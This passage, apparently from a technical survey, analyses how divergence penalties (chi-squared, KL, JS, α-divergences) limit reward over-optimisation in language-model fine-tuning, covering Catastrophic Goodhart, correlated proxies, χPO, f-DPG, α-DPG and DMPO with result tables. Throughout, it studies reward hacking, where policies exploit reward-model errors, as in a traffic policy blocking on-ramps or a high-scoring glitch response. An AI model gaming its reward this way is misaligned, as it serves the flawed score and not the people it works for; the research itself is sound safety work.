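where χ² is the chi-squared divergence and s is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. Suppose s is 0.5 and the divergence is 2. The average error can then rise by at most 1 point, so if the score has risen by 3 points, at least 2 of them are real.

The KL divergence and s together do not limit how much the average error can increase. Suppose the reward model is right about every response except one, which has a reference probability of one in a million and a score 100 points too high. Then s is 0.1. Raising that response's probability to one in a hundred increases the average error by 1 point, the most the chi-squared bound allows. This is the first change in the earlier table of divergences, with a chi-squared divergence of 50 and a KL of 0.08. If the response instead has a reference probability of one in a trillion and a score 100,000 points too high,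 s is still 0.1. But raising its probability to one in a thousand increases the average error by 100 points, with a KL of only 0.02.

A KL bound needs information about the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. For any t > 0, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

E_π[e] ≤ (KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_{π_ref}[exp(t·e)])/t.

If the error's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best choice of t limits the rise in average error to σ√(2KL). Mroueh (2024) proves this bound for the reward itself in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The square-root growth in the scaling experiments is therefore the fastest that any training algorithm can achieve unless the rewards have heavier tails.

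Where the KL bound applies, it can be much tighter than the chi-squared bound. For example, in best-of-100 sampling with a score that is pure, normally distributed error, the KL divergence is 3.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 24.6. The error actually rises by 2.5 standard deviations, compared with a KL bound of 2.7 and a chi-squared bound of 7.0.

Other divergences give less protection. If all errors lie within an interval of width W, the average error can rise by at most W times the total variation distance from the reference model. That distance is at most √(KL/2) for either direction of KL and √(2·JS) for JS, so every penalty discussed so far gives some protection against bounded errors. Mroueh considers bounded errors unrealistic because most reward models can output any number.

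If errors in the reward can be arbitrarily large, keeping forward KL, JS or total variation small does not limit the average error. Suppose a policy moves a small probability q onto responses with errors above t. The forward KL is at most −log(1 − q), however rare those responses were under the reference model, while the average error rises by roughly qt. If q = 1/√t, then as t increases, the average error grows without limit and the forward KL shrinks to zero.

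The table shows when a small divergence guarantees a small rise in average error.

| Errors under the reference policy | Chi-squared | Reverse KL | Forward KL, JS, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded, light tails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heavy tails, finite variance | Yes | No | No |
| Infinite variance | No | No | No |

A penalty that grows faster than u² would cover some of the cases in the last row, but would constrain the policy even more.

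### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the score has heavy tails under the reference model, some policies have an average score as high as you like and a reverse KL from that model as close to zero as you like. Heavy tails mean that the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

The proof uses a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Responses with errors above 1,000 then have a total probability of one in a billion under the reference model, and their average error is 1,500. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises the average error by 1.5 points, at a KL of 0.013. A policy that produces errors above a million once in a million responses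 also raises the average by 1.5 points, but its KL is only 0.00003. If these responses are made slightly more frequent at each threshold, the average error grows without limit as the threshold rises, while the KL still falls to zero. The chi-squared divergences of the two example policies are 500 and 500,000, so a chi-squared penalty would rule both out.

If true reward has light tails, a policy this close to the reference model can't earn much more true reward than the reference model does, so almost all of its extra score comes from errors in the reward.

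The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL would both grow during training, possibly along with true reward. A model with a limited response length has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards are technically bounded. The result therefore matters only if the rewards look heavy-tailed over a wide range. Clipping the reward prevents the problem but distorts the goal where extreme outcomes matter, as in trading shares.

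With light tails, the outcome depends on whether the errors are related to quality. If error and true reward are independent across the reference model's responses, the factor exp(r̂/β) in the optimal policy splits into the product of exp(r/β) and exp(e/β). The policy's true reward is then the same as if it had been trained on the true reward with the same β. The errors increase the KL without reducing the true reward, and lowering β keeps improving quality.

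To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores of the written texts looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would score too highly. The Llama model would almost never produce the best of these sequences, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, while its average score would be less than 0.03 higher.

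These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, although a stronger search might still find extreme scores. Over-optimisation happens anyway, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have nonzero errors. Selecting for very high scores then yields mediocre responses with large errors, even though better responses exist. Under a KL penalty, light tails limit the total error but don't prevent mediocre responses from being selected over better ones.

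### A proxy that correlates with the truth

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the premise that score and true reward are correlated on ordinary behaviour, which a designer can reasonably know. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive as people do. But a policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move.

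Let ρ be the correlation between score and true reward under the reference policy, with ρ > 0, and measure each in units of its own standard deviation. The score is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits how far the average remainder can shift, so

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in score − √(1 − ρ²)·√(2χ²))/ρ.

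Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximising the score minus a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence. By the budget argument, this gives the same policies as an ordinary chi-squared penalty with a suitable β. The penalty has to be stronger when the correlation is weaker.

For a single prompt, the gain in true reward under a chi-squared penalty can be calculated exactly as well as bounded. As long as no response's probability has dropped to zero, the optimal density ratio is u = 1 + (r̂ − average r̂)/β, and the gain is the covariance between score and true reward under the reference policy, divided by β. The gain is therefore positive whenever the two are positively correlated, however badly the reward model misjudges rare responses. Once some responses have reached zero probability, further gains as β falls depend on the covariance among the remaining responses,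 which can be negative. A chi-squared penalty therefore delays over-optimisation but does not rule it out at small β.

In the following example, a prompt has a dull response with a score and true reward of 0, a good one with a score and true reward of 1, and a glitch with a score of 3 and a true reward of −10. Under the reference policy, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.74. For each penalty, β is chosen so that the optimal policy has an average score of 1.01.

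| Penalty | Dull | Good | Glitch | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.49 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.93 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.013 | 0.974 | 0.013 | 0.85 |
| Reverse KL | 0.125 | 0.807 | 0.068 | 0.12 |
| Forward KL | 0.332 | 0.496 | 0.172 | −1.22 |

The reward model scores all four trained policies equally, but the reverse KL and forward KL policies are worse than the reference policy. This follows from the pattern in the earlier three-response example, where forward KL put the most probability on the extremes and chi-squared put the least. The order would reverse if the reward model had scored the rare response too low.

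In their language model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a small reward model and treated a larger one's score as the true reward. The starting model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best weight for each penalty, the median over five seeds was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for reverse KL, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.27. The chi-squared runs were more consistent and worked over a wider range of weights, but the difference between the medians is small compared with the improvement either penalty gave over training without one.

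They also ran four simulations in which actions affect later situations. What the penalty compared mattered more there. A penalty on the distribution of situations the policy encounters and actions it takes worked better than one on its individual choices, because small changes to each action can add up to very different situations. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but not for an agent that works over many steps.

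### Chi-squared preference optimisation

χPO, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, brings chi-squared protection to training on preference pairs. It changes one line of DPO, replacing log u in the margin with the link function

φ(u) = u + log u.

The loss for a pair is then −log σ(β[φ(u_w) − φ(u_l)]). If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, χPO also clips the margin to [−2R_max, 2R_max].

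The u term in the link function comes from the chi-squared penalty. It guards against errors in the reward by capping the optimal density ratio at about 1 + R_max/β, compared with exp(R_max/β) under reverse KL. The log u term comes from the added KL penalty, which is needed for the derivation from preference pairs.

The protection is easiest to derive when there is a separate reward model and a plain chi-squared penalty. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises E_π[r̂] − βχ², and let π* be any policy we would like to match. By the error bound, π̂ falls short of π* in true reward by at most

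s√(2χ²(π*)) + βχ²(π*) + [s√(2χ²(π̂)) − βχ²(π̂)].

The term in square brackets is the damage that reward errors can do to the trained policy, minus the penalty on that policy. This difference never exceeds s²/(2β), however far the policy moves from the reference model. With β = s/√(2χ²(π*)), the total shortfall is at most 2s√(2χ²(π*)). A KL penalty can't offset the damage this way, because the error can grow exponentially faster than the KL.

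Since s shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n preference pairs, the shortfall does too. The theorem for χPO has the same form. With high probability, the shortfall is at most of order

V·exp(2R_max)·√(C·log(N)/n),

where N is the number of policies under consideration, V limits the reward differences that those policies can imply, and C = 1 + 2χ²(π*) is the coverage coefficient of π*. C measures how well samples from the reference model cover the policy's responses. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one half has C = 2, and if the reference probability is one in a thousand, C = 1,000.

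In offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from a fixed dataset, this is called a single-policy guarantee because only the policy we want to match has to be well covered. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C among all the policies considered, so one badly covered policy with an overestimated reward can ruin the result.

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this difference matters. For one prompt, a safe response has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 1/2. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. There is at least a 6% chance that neither rare response appears in the n pairs. The data then can't show which of the two is better, and the reward model may rate the wrong one higher.

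If β is below 1/(2 log n), the DPO policy puts more probability on the wrong rare response than on the safe one. A larger β avoids this but keeps the policy too close to the reference model on another prompt, where the best response leads by only 0.35/log n, so DPO gives that response at most two thirds of the time. DPO's loss therefore shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any β. χPO can use a β of about 1/√n, which gives the wrong response a probability of only about 1/√n, and χPO's loss shrinks as 1/√n. Going from a thousand pairs to a million cuts 1/log n by half and 1/√n by a factor of 32.

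In this example, DPO with a small β also lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, an extreme case of likelihood displacement. χPO raises the probability of the safe response.

The experiments are preliminary. Huang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and measured win rates over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
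| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is smaller than the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings better. At β = 0.005, DPO collapses, while χPO still wins about half of its comparisons.

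As in the comparison of SquaredPO with DPO, part of χPO's stability comes from a stronger penalty at the same β. If the rejected response keeps its reference probability, a margin of 1 at β = 0.005 requires the preferred response to become about 196 times more likely under χPO and e^200 times more likely under DPO. A comparison with DPO at β well above 0.05 would show how much of the stability comes from the chi-squared term itself.

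The guarantee also depends on the strong assumptions that the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimal policy is among those under consideration, and the pairs come from the reference model. The factor exp(2R_max) is about 7 when rewards span one point and about 22,000 when they span five. It arises because people almost always agree when one response is much better, so the size of the gap is hard to estimate from their choices. The best β depends on C, which a developer does not know. A single default β works for every π*, but the shortfall then grows with C instead of √C.

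A penalty that limits overrated responses also limits good responses that the reference model rarely writes. Under the earlier cap of 11, for a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, a correct proof that the reference model writes once in 10,000 attempts would appear in only about one response in 900. If an automatic checker can confirm that the proof is right, the cap greatly limits a good response and provides little useful protection.

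### How much data each penalty needs

The same trade-off appears when we measure loss on the penalised objective, which is reward minus divergence. If the estimated reward is off by a small amount Δ(y) for each response, after removing any constant, then optimising the estimate loses about

E_{π_ref}[Δ²/f''(u)]/(2β).

For chi-squared, f'' is 1, so only the average squared error under the reference model matters. For reverse KL, f'' is 1/u, so each squared error is multiplied by u, which gives the average squared error under the trained policy instead. Forward KL puts still more weight on errors in responses that are more common under the trained policy than under the reference model.

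*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves results that match this formula for a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, halving the loss takes about twice as much data, whereas halving a loss in plain reward usually takes four times as much. The paper also proves that, under reverse KL, every algorithm needs more data the more poorly the dataset covers the optimal policy. If f'' never falls below some positive constant, as with chi-squared, the amount of data needed does not depend on this coverage, and a simple method that fits the reward and optimises it is enough.

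A developer who can collect new labels during training has another solution, which is to label the policy's own responses. Wu and colleagues analyse this online setting for any f that satisfies the f-DPO conditions, which exclude plain chi-squared and total variation. In each round, the current policy and the previous one each write a response, a person picks the better one, and the algorithm refits the reward. The algorithm also adds a bonus to responses whose reward is still uncertain, to encourage the policy to try them. After T rounds, the total loss (regret) is of order log T, so the average loss per round falls almost as fast as 1/T.

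The bonus takes a lot of computation. A second algorithm needs no bonus because it samples more often where the policy is most sensitive to the reward, and its final loss is of order 1/T. It did better than the first algorithm in the simulations.

The log T rate is the same for every f, but the guarantee also depends on the constant discussed earlier, the largest value of 1/(u·f''(u)). For forward KL, this constant is the largest density ratio u, which has no general upper limit when β is small. The guarantee is then of little use for any realistic number of rounds.

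These results have two limits. A strong penalty makes its own objective easier to learn partly because the model has to change less from the reference model, so a small loss on that objective doesn't mean high reward. The theorems also assume that the true reward is one of the candidates the algorithm can fit, so errors disappear with enough data. A reward model that can't represent what people value would keep some error no matter how much data it was trained on.

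### Reward hacking at a small divergence

Divergence from the reference model measures uncertainty about the reward well only if the preference data come from that model, but developers often use data from other models. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that penalties can then fail even when the policy stays close to the reference model.

Responses that rarely appear in the data can cause two kinds of failure. A poor response may win its only comparison by luck, which happens 27% of the time if its reward is one point lower than its rival's. Training then raises its probability. A good response may also lose its only comparison, and training then lowers its probability, even if the reference model was right to favour it.

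Rashidinejad and Tian prove that each failure can happen with only three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. However large the dataset, DPO has a nearly 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 points to the first failure, or more than 0.1 points to the second. The same holds for χPO when β is at most ⅓ for the first failure and at most 1 for the second. These results don't contradict the χPO guarantee, which assumes data from the reference model.

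Their experiments with Llama-3-8B fit this explanation. Two settings used preference pairs from existing datasets. In the other two, the starting model wrote the responses and a reward model ranked them. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and on Arena-Hard, a similar test.

| Source of the responses | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, χPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, χPO |
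|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data, HelpSteer2 | 18.5% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 5.1% |
| Existing data, UltraFeedback | 22.5% | 13.2% | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| Own responses, HelpSteer2 prompts | 40.9% | 42.1% | 29.6% | 35.8% |
| Own responses, UltraFeedback prompts | 44.2% | 44.3% | 38.4% | 34.7% |

χPO did clearly worse than DPO on data from other sources and about as well on the model's own responses. The settings also differ in the starting model, which was much stronger in the last two, so the source of the data may not be the only reason.

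Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, uses a weighted form of entropy instead of a divergence penalty. It also adds a term that keeps preferred responses likely, and it gradually adjusts the labels so that rarely compared pairs stop affecting the model. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 31.5% and 27.0% with the two existing datasets. How cautiously it treats a pair of responses depends on how often the data compare them. A divergence to the reference model cannot measure that frequency when another model wrote the responses.

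## Choosing a target distribution and a divergence to it

An f-divergence can also be the training loss. A developer specifies a target distribution p over responses and trains the policy π to minimise D_f(π, p), instead of maximising reward minus a penalty. The ratio inside f is then π/p rather than π/π_ref. As shown earlier, maximising reward with a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to an implied target. Specifying that target explicitly lets the developer change the divergence without changing the target.

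Writing down the target also helps when a goal concerns the whole distribution. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) wanted half of a model's short biographies to contain more female than male pronouns. Their target multiplies the reference probability of each such biography by e^λ and rescales. This is the same as giving those biographies a reward of λ, but one has to solve for the λ that produces the desired half, because it depends on how often the reference model already writes them.

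### One optimum, different routes

For every divergence in the earlier table, D_f(π, p) is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise. If the policy can match the target and training runs to the end, the choice of divergence doesn't affect the result. The choice matters when the network can't represent the target or training stops early, because training then ends at a policy that differs from the target, and the divergences rank such policies differently.

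*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a prompt has three answers. The first and third are correct, and the target distribution is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The table shows the divergence of three policies from this target, with the paper's α converted to the scale used here.

| Policy | Forward KL (α = 1) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | Reverse KL (α → 0) |
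|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.1 | infinite |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.3 | infinite |
| (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.6 | infinite |

Forward KL ranks the first policy best because that policy splits probability fairly between the two correct answers, even though it is wrong a third of the time. At α = 0.1, the first policy ranks last of the three, below even the policy that almost never gives one of the correct answers.

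Kruszewski and colleagues prove an identity that explains the change. Let q be the policy's success rate and π_c its distribution over correct answers alone. For α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π, p) = (1 − q^(1−α))/(α(1−α)) + q^(1−α) D_α(π_c, p).

The first term measures errors and the second measures lost variety among correct answers. Under forward KL, the error term is only −log q. As α approaches zero, the error term grows like (1 − q)/α, while the variety term stays finite. At α = 0.01, raising the second policy's success rate from 90% to 91% would lower the divergence by about 1.0, while evening out its eight-to-one preference between the correct answers would lower it by only 0.3.

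The terms "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe how different divergences rank policies that don't match the target. They describe the outcome of training when the network can't represent the target distribution, or when training stops before the policy reaches it.

### A policy gradient for any divergence

To minimise D_f(π, p) directly, we would need samples from p, which are usually unavailable. Go and colleagues solve this with f-DPG, where DPG stands for distributional policy gradient. Writing the divergence as Σ p(y) f(π(y)/p(y)) and differentiating gives

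∇D_f(π, p) = Σ f'(π/p) ∇π = E_π[f'(π/p) ∇log π].

The gradient of the divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so minimising the divergence is an ordinary policy gradient method in which each response receives the pseudo-reward −f'(π/p). The pseudo-reward changes during training, unlike a normal reward, because it depends on how likely the response currently is. Subtracting a constant, such as the average pseudo-reward, can reduce noise without changing the expected gradient.

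The table gives the pseudo-reward for several values of p/π, shifted so that it is zero when the policy and the target agree.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | p = 0 | p/π = 0.01 | p/π = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | −1 | −0.99 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | −∞ | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| JS | ½ log((1 + p/π)/2) | −0.35 | −0.34 | 2.0 |
| Total variation | ½ or −½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

Forward KL gives a very large pseudo-reward to a response that the policy produces too rarely, and nearly the same pseudo-reward to all responses that the policy produces too often. Reverse KL heavily penalizes text that is unlikely under the target, and it cannot be used when the target gives some text zero probability. JS avoids both extremes. The pseudo-reward for total variation does not depend on the size of the mismatch, so it keeps jumping between ½ and −½ even when the policy is very close to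 the target.

The developer usually knows the target p only up to a constant, so p = P/Z, where Z is the sum of P over all possible texts. Since Z is also the average of P/π over samples from the policy π, f-DPG uses those samples to keep a running estimate of Z. In a test where Go and colleagues knew the true Z, using it instead of the estimate made no significant difference.

The effect of an error in the normalizing constant Z depends on the divergence. Under forward KL, the error rescales the pseudo-rewards. Under reverse KL, it adds a constant, which subtracting the baseline removes. Under JS and total variation, it shifts the point at which a response counts as too rare, so training moves the policy toward the wrong balance.

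### Sampling from the target or reweighting towards it

If the target is the reference model with unacceptable responses removed, a developer can sample from it by rejection sampling, which means generating responses from the reference model and discarding the unacceptable ones. This is simple but can be slow. If a share Z of responses is acceptable, getting each acceptable response takes 1/Z attempts on average. One of Go and colleagues' targets required the word "Wikileaks", which appeared in eight of every million GPT-2 samples, so each acceptable response would take about 125,000 attempts.

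Supervised training on the responses that pass the filter minimises forward KL to the filtered target. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a common and much older method, is therefore a special case of choosing a target distribution and minimising a divergence to it. Its weakness is that the model can overfit the fixed pool of samples.

The alternative is to sample from the policy and weight each response by p/π, as f-DPG does under forward KL. At first, when the policy equals the reference model, acceptable responses have a weight of 1/Z and all others have a weight of zero. The same small share of samples is therefore useful at the start, but that share grows as the policy improves.

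Reweighting has a different problem when the policy gives a good response very little probability. Suppose the target gives a response a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.0001. Its weight is 1,000, which corrects for the difference on average, but the response has only a 5% chance of appearing in a batch of 512 samples. Most updates therefore don't include it, and the occasional one that does pushes its probability up very strongly. A method that estimates the forward KL loss from a few samples may therefore not show the mass-covering behavior of the exact loss.

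### What the 2023 experiments found

Go and colleagues compared the four losses on 13 tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and texts of 40 tokens. In the sentiment task, all four losses used the same target, implied by a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.1. Training with reverse KL produced the most positive text and the least variety, with a self-BLEU of 0.70 compared with 0.62 for forward KL. It also did not reduce the other three divergences from the target, while each of the other losses reduced all four divergences.

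When the goal was to include a given word, JS training succeeded in 66% of texts, total variation and reverse KL each in 60%, and forward KL in 45%. The standard deviations are between 9 and 20 points, so only forward KL stands out. Forward KL training did worst even when Go and colleagues measured the result in forward KL, probably because its pseudo-rewards were noisy. They recommended JS as a default. In the sentiment task, the ranking held for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

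Go and colleagues tested a case where the policy could match the target exactly. They took a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to become the original GPT-2 again. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered as the policy converged on the target. Under forward KL, entropy never dropped this way, but progress was slow, and the policy moved away from the target as measured by total variation. The early drop under reverse KL is mode-seeking, and it occurred in a model that could represent every mode. A developer who had stopped the run at that point would have kept a policy with too little variety, even though the loss was minimized at the target.

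### Filtering out wrong answers

Kruszewski and colleagues apply this approach to verifiable rewards. Their target is p = π_ref·v/Z, where v is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and Z is the reference model's success rate on the problem. This target removes the wrong answers and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities of the correct ones. Training with a reverse KL penalty also leads to this target as the penalty coefficient β approaches zero.

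Their algorithm, α-DPG, uses the α-divergences as losses. After removing constants, a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns

(p/π)^α.

At α = 0.001, close to reverse KL, the reward for every correct answer is almost exactly 1, and the method is nearly the same as reinforcement learning without a penalty. At α = 1, the reward is 10 for a correct answer that the policy writes ten times too rarely and 0.1 for one that it writes ten times too often. This is close to inverse probability scaling, except that the reference probability in the numerator preserves the original odds instead of evening them out.

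The choice of α also changes how much each problem influences the update. With an exact Z, the reward for a correct answer before training is 1/Z^α. At α = 1, this is 10 on a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time and 1.25 on one that it solves 80% of the time, so the two problems have equal total influence. Under an ordinary 0-or-1 reward, the easier problem has eight times the influence of the harder one. A larger α may therefore help with hard problems by giving them more influence, an effect unrelated to the variety of answers within a problem.

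In practice the algorithm estimates Z from the four answers it samples per problem. Estimating Z from 128 reference samples instead gave no clear improvement, which makes sense because an error in Z only rescales the rewards for that problem. Sampling takes no more compute than in GRPO, but the method also needs the reference model's probability for each correct answer, which GRPO without a penalty does not need.

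α-DPG also caps (p/π)^α at 11, because training is otherwise unstable when α is 0.5 or more. At the first step, the four-answer estimate of Z sets a tighter limit. The estimate is then the share of the four answers that are correct, so at α = 1 a correct answer earns at most 4. On a problem that the reference model solves once in a hundred attempts, an exact Z would give it 100. What Kruszewski and colleagues call forward KL therefore starts out giving the hardest problems less weight than exact forward KL would.

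### Results in theorem proving

The experiments used Lean, a system that checks formal proofs automatically. Kruszewski and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover, trained it on about 10,000 problems for 200 steps, and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. They call pass@1 "precision" and pass@256 "coverage". The baselines include GRPO with and without a KL penalty, GPG (a simplified relative of GRPO), a variant of GRPO that favours unlikely correct proofs, and a method that optimises pass@k directly.

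| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Optimising pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 1 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.1 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| GRPO favouring unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.04 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
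| α-DPG, α = 0.001 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.003 | 72.2% | 83.5% |

Changing α trades precision against coverage. GRPO without a penalty solved 162 of the 200 problems within 256 attempts, 11 fewer than the reference model, while α-DPG at α = 0.75 solved 177. GRPO also reduced the diversity of the proofs more. The entropy of the lemmas they used fell from 4.14 to 2.60 under GRPO but only to 3.87 at α = 0.75, and on one problem the researchers examined, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

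Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Each problem counts for half a percentage point of pass@256, so the best α-DPG model solved only four more problems than the reference model and three more than GRPO with a KL penalty. Pass@256 also varied erratically between neighbouring settings, from 84.5% at α = 0.05 to 86.0% at 0.04 and 81.5% at 0.03, so the good result at α = 0.04 may be luck.

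Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that variety disappears because of the divergence used to approximate the target rather than the target itself. They are right that this target is as varied as the reference model's correct answers. But the comparison with plain GRPO changes more than the divergence, because GRPO without a penalty has no reference model in its objective and so nothing that preserves the proportions of correct proofs.

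GRPO with β = 0.1 is a better control. Its target multiplies the odds of success by e^10, which would raise a 1% success rate under the reference model to 99.5%. This target is almost the same as the filtered one, but GRPO approaches it through reverse KL. The run lost no coverage and finished within about a point of forward KL on both measures. Plain GRPO's loss of coverage therefore seems to come mostly from the missing penalty and less from the direction of the divergence.

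None of these models came close to the target, which would solve on the first attempt every problem the reference model can solve. Training included only about ten attempts at each problem, far too few to learn the right proportions of rare proofs. The results mostly show how far and in which direction each loss moved the model in 200 steps. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest gradually increasing the emphasis on precision during training to find out whether the training path or the limits of the network matter more, but leave this test for later.

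### Matching rewards within a group

The method proposed in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), avoids estimating Z over all texts. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and DMPO defines a target over these eight alone:

p_i = exp(r_i/τ)/Σ_j exp(r_j/τ).

The temperature τ is 1/15 in the main experiments, so a response whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's has 4.5 times its target probability. The target does not depend on the reference model. DMPO adds the mean of (p_i − q_i)² to the GRPO loss with a weight of 2, where p_i is the target probability of response i and q_i is its probability under a softmax of the responses' average log-probabilities per token.

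The paper presents this as an approximation to forward KL, but the connection is loose. It uses squared error because that keeps the gradients bounded, but the same property means the loss lacks forward KL's unlimited penalty for omissions. Responses outside the group also have no effect on the loss.

Averaging over tokens weakens the connection further. Suppose two responses of 400 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.30 and −0.35. The policy generates the first about 500 million times as often as the second, yet q gives it odds of only 1.05 to 1. If both receive the same reward, the loss is close to zero and barely corrects the imbalance. When rewards differ, q is usually much flatter than p, so the extra term mainly pushes the policy towards the better responses.

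The main tests were ten kinds of hard optimisation problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The quality ratio compares a model's solution with a standard solver's and counts invalid solutions as zero. In each column, all methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | Text problems | Visual problems | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.1% | 38.4% | 42.5% |
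| GSPO | 41.2% | 39.7% | 42.1% |
| GPG | 32.7% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| ClipCov | 41.3% | 38.3% | 42.3% |
| DMPO | 43.9% | 43.1% | 44.5% |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses whole-sequence probabilities, and ClipCov limits updates on tokens that would reduce entropy quickly. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks. DMPO had the best result in every column, but its advantage almost disappeared on seven visual reasoning benchmarks outside the training tasks, where it averaged 37.1% against 36.8% for GRPO.

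The evidence on variety is less direct. With 16 attempts at each visual problem, DMPO reached a quality ratio of 58.3% and GRPO 51.9%, which suggests that DMPO's additional attempts were useful. However, DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO during training. The runs also had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether an ordinary penalty would have given some of the same benefit.

The method adds little training time, taking 125 seconds per step compared with 109 for GRPO, but it needs tuning. Lowering τ from 1/15 to 1/20 reduced the quality ratio on visual problems from 43.1% to 38.2%, slightly below GRPO's.

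### Fitting a target on preference pairs

*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to stored preference pairs, so training generates no text. It keeps the target implied by a reverse KL penalty and varies the loss, whereas f-DPO varies the penalty and keeps the logistic loss.

With only two responses, the target reduces to the probability that each one is better. The policy's version of this probability is σ(m), where m is the usual DPO margin, β(log u_w − log u_l). Most datasets record only which response won, so Han and colleagues set the target to 1 − ε for the winner and ε for the loser, with a small ε. The loss for a pair is

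(1 − ε) f(σ(m)/(1 − ε)) + ε f(σ(−m)/ε).

Choosing f(u) = −log u and letting ε go to zero gives the DPO loss. DPO therefore combines a reverse KL penalty, which determines the margin, with a forward KL loss, which fits the recorded choices. (Han and colleagues use the opposite names for the two directions.) Choosing f(u) = u log u gives EXO, an earlier method that fits the same choices with reverse KL.

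For a single pair, the loss is minimized at σ(m) = 1 − ε for every choice of f, which is a margin of 4.6 when ε = 0.01. The choice of f matters when the model can't fit every pair. Under forward KL, the gradient with respect to the margin is largest for the pairs the model gets most wrong, with magnitude 0.98 at m = −5. Under reverse KL, the magnitude is 1.15 at m = 0 but only 0.06 at m = −5. Pairs that strongly contradict the rest of the data therefore have little effect under reverse KL, which is useful if their labels are mistakes but harmful if they record a minority's real preference.

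Han and colleagues tested the losses on Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The best α-divergence had α = 0.1, near the reverse KL end of the range. The table shows how often each model's output beat the starting model's output and the preferred response in the dataset.

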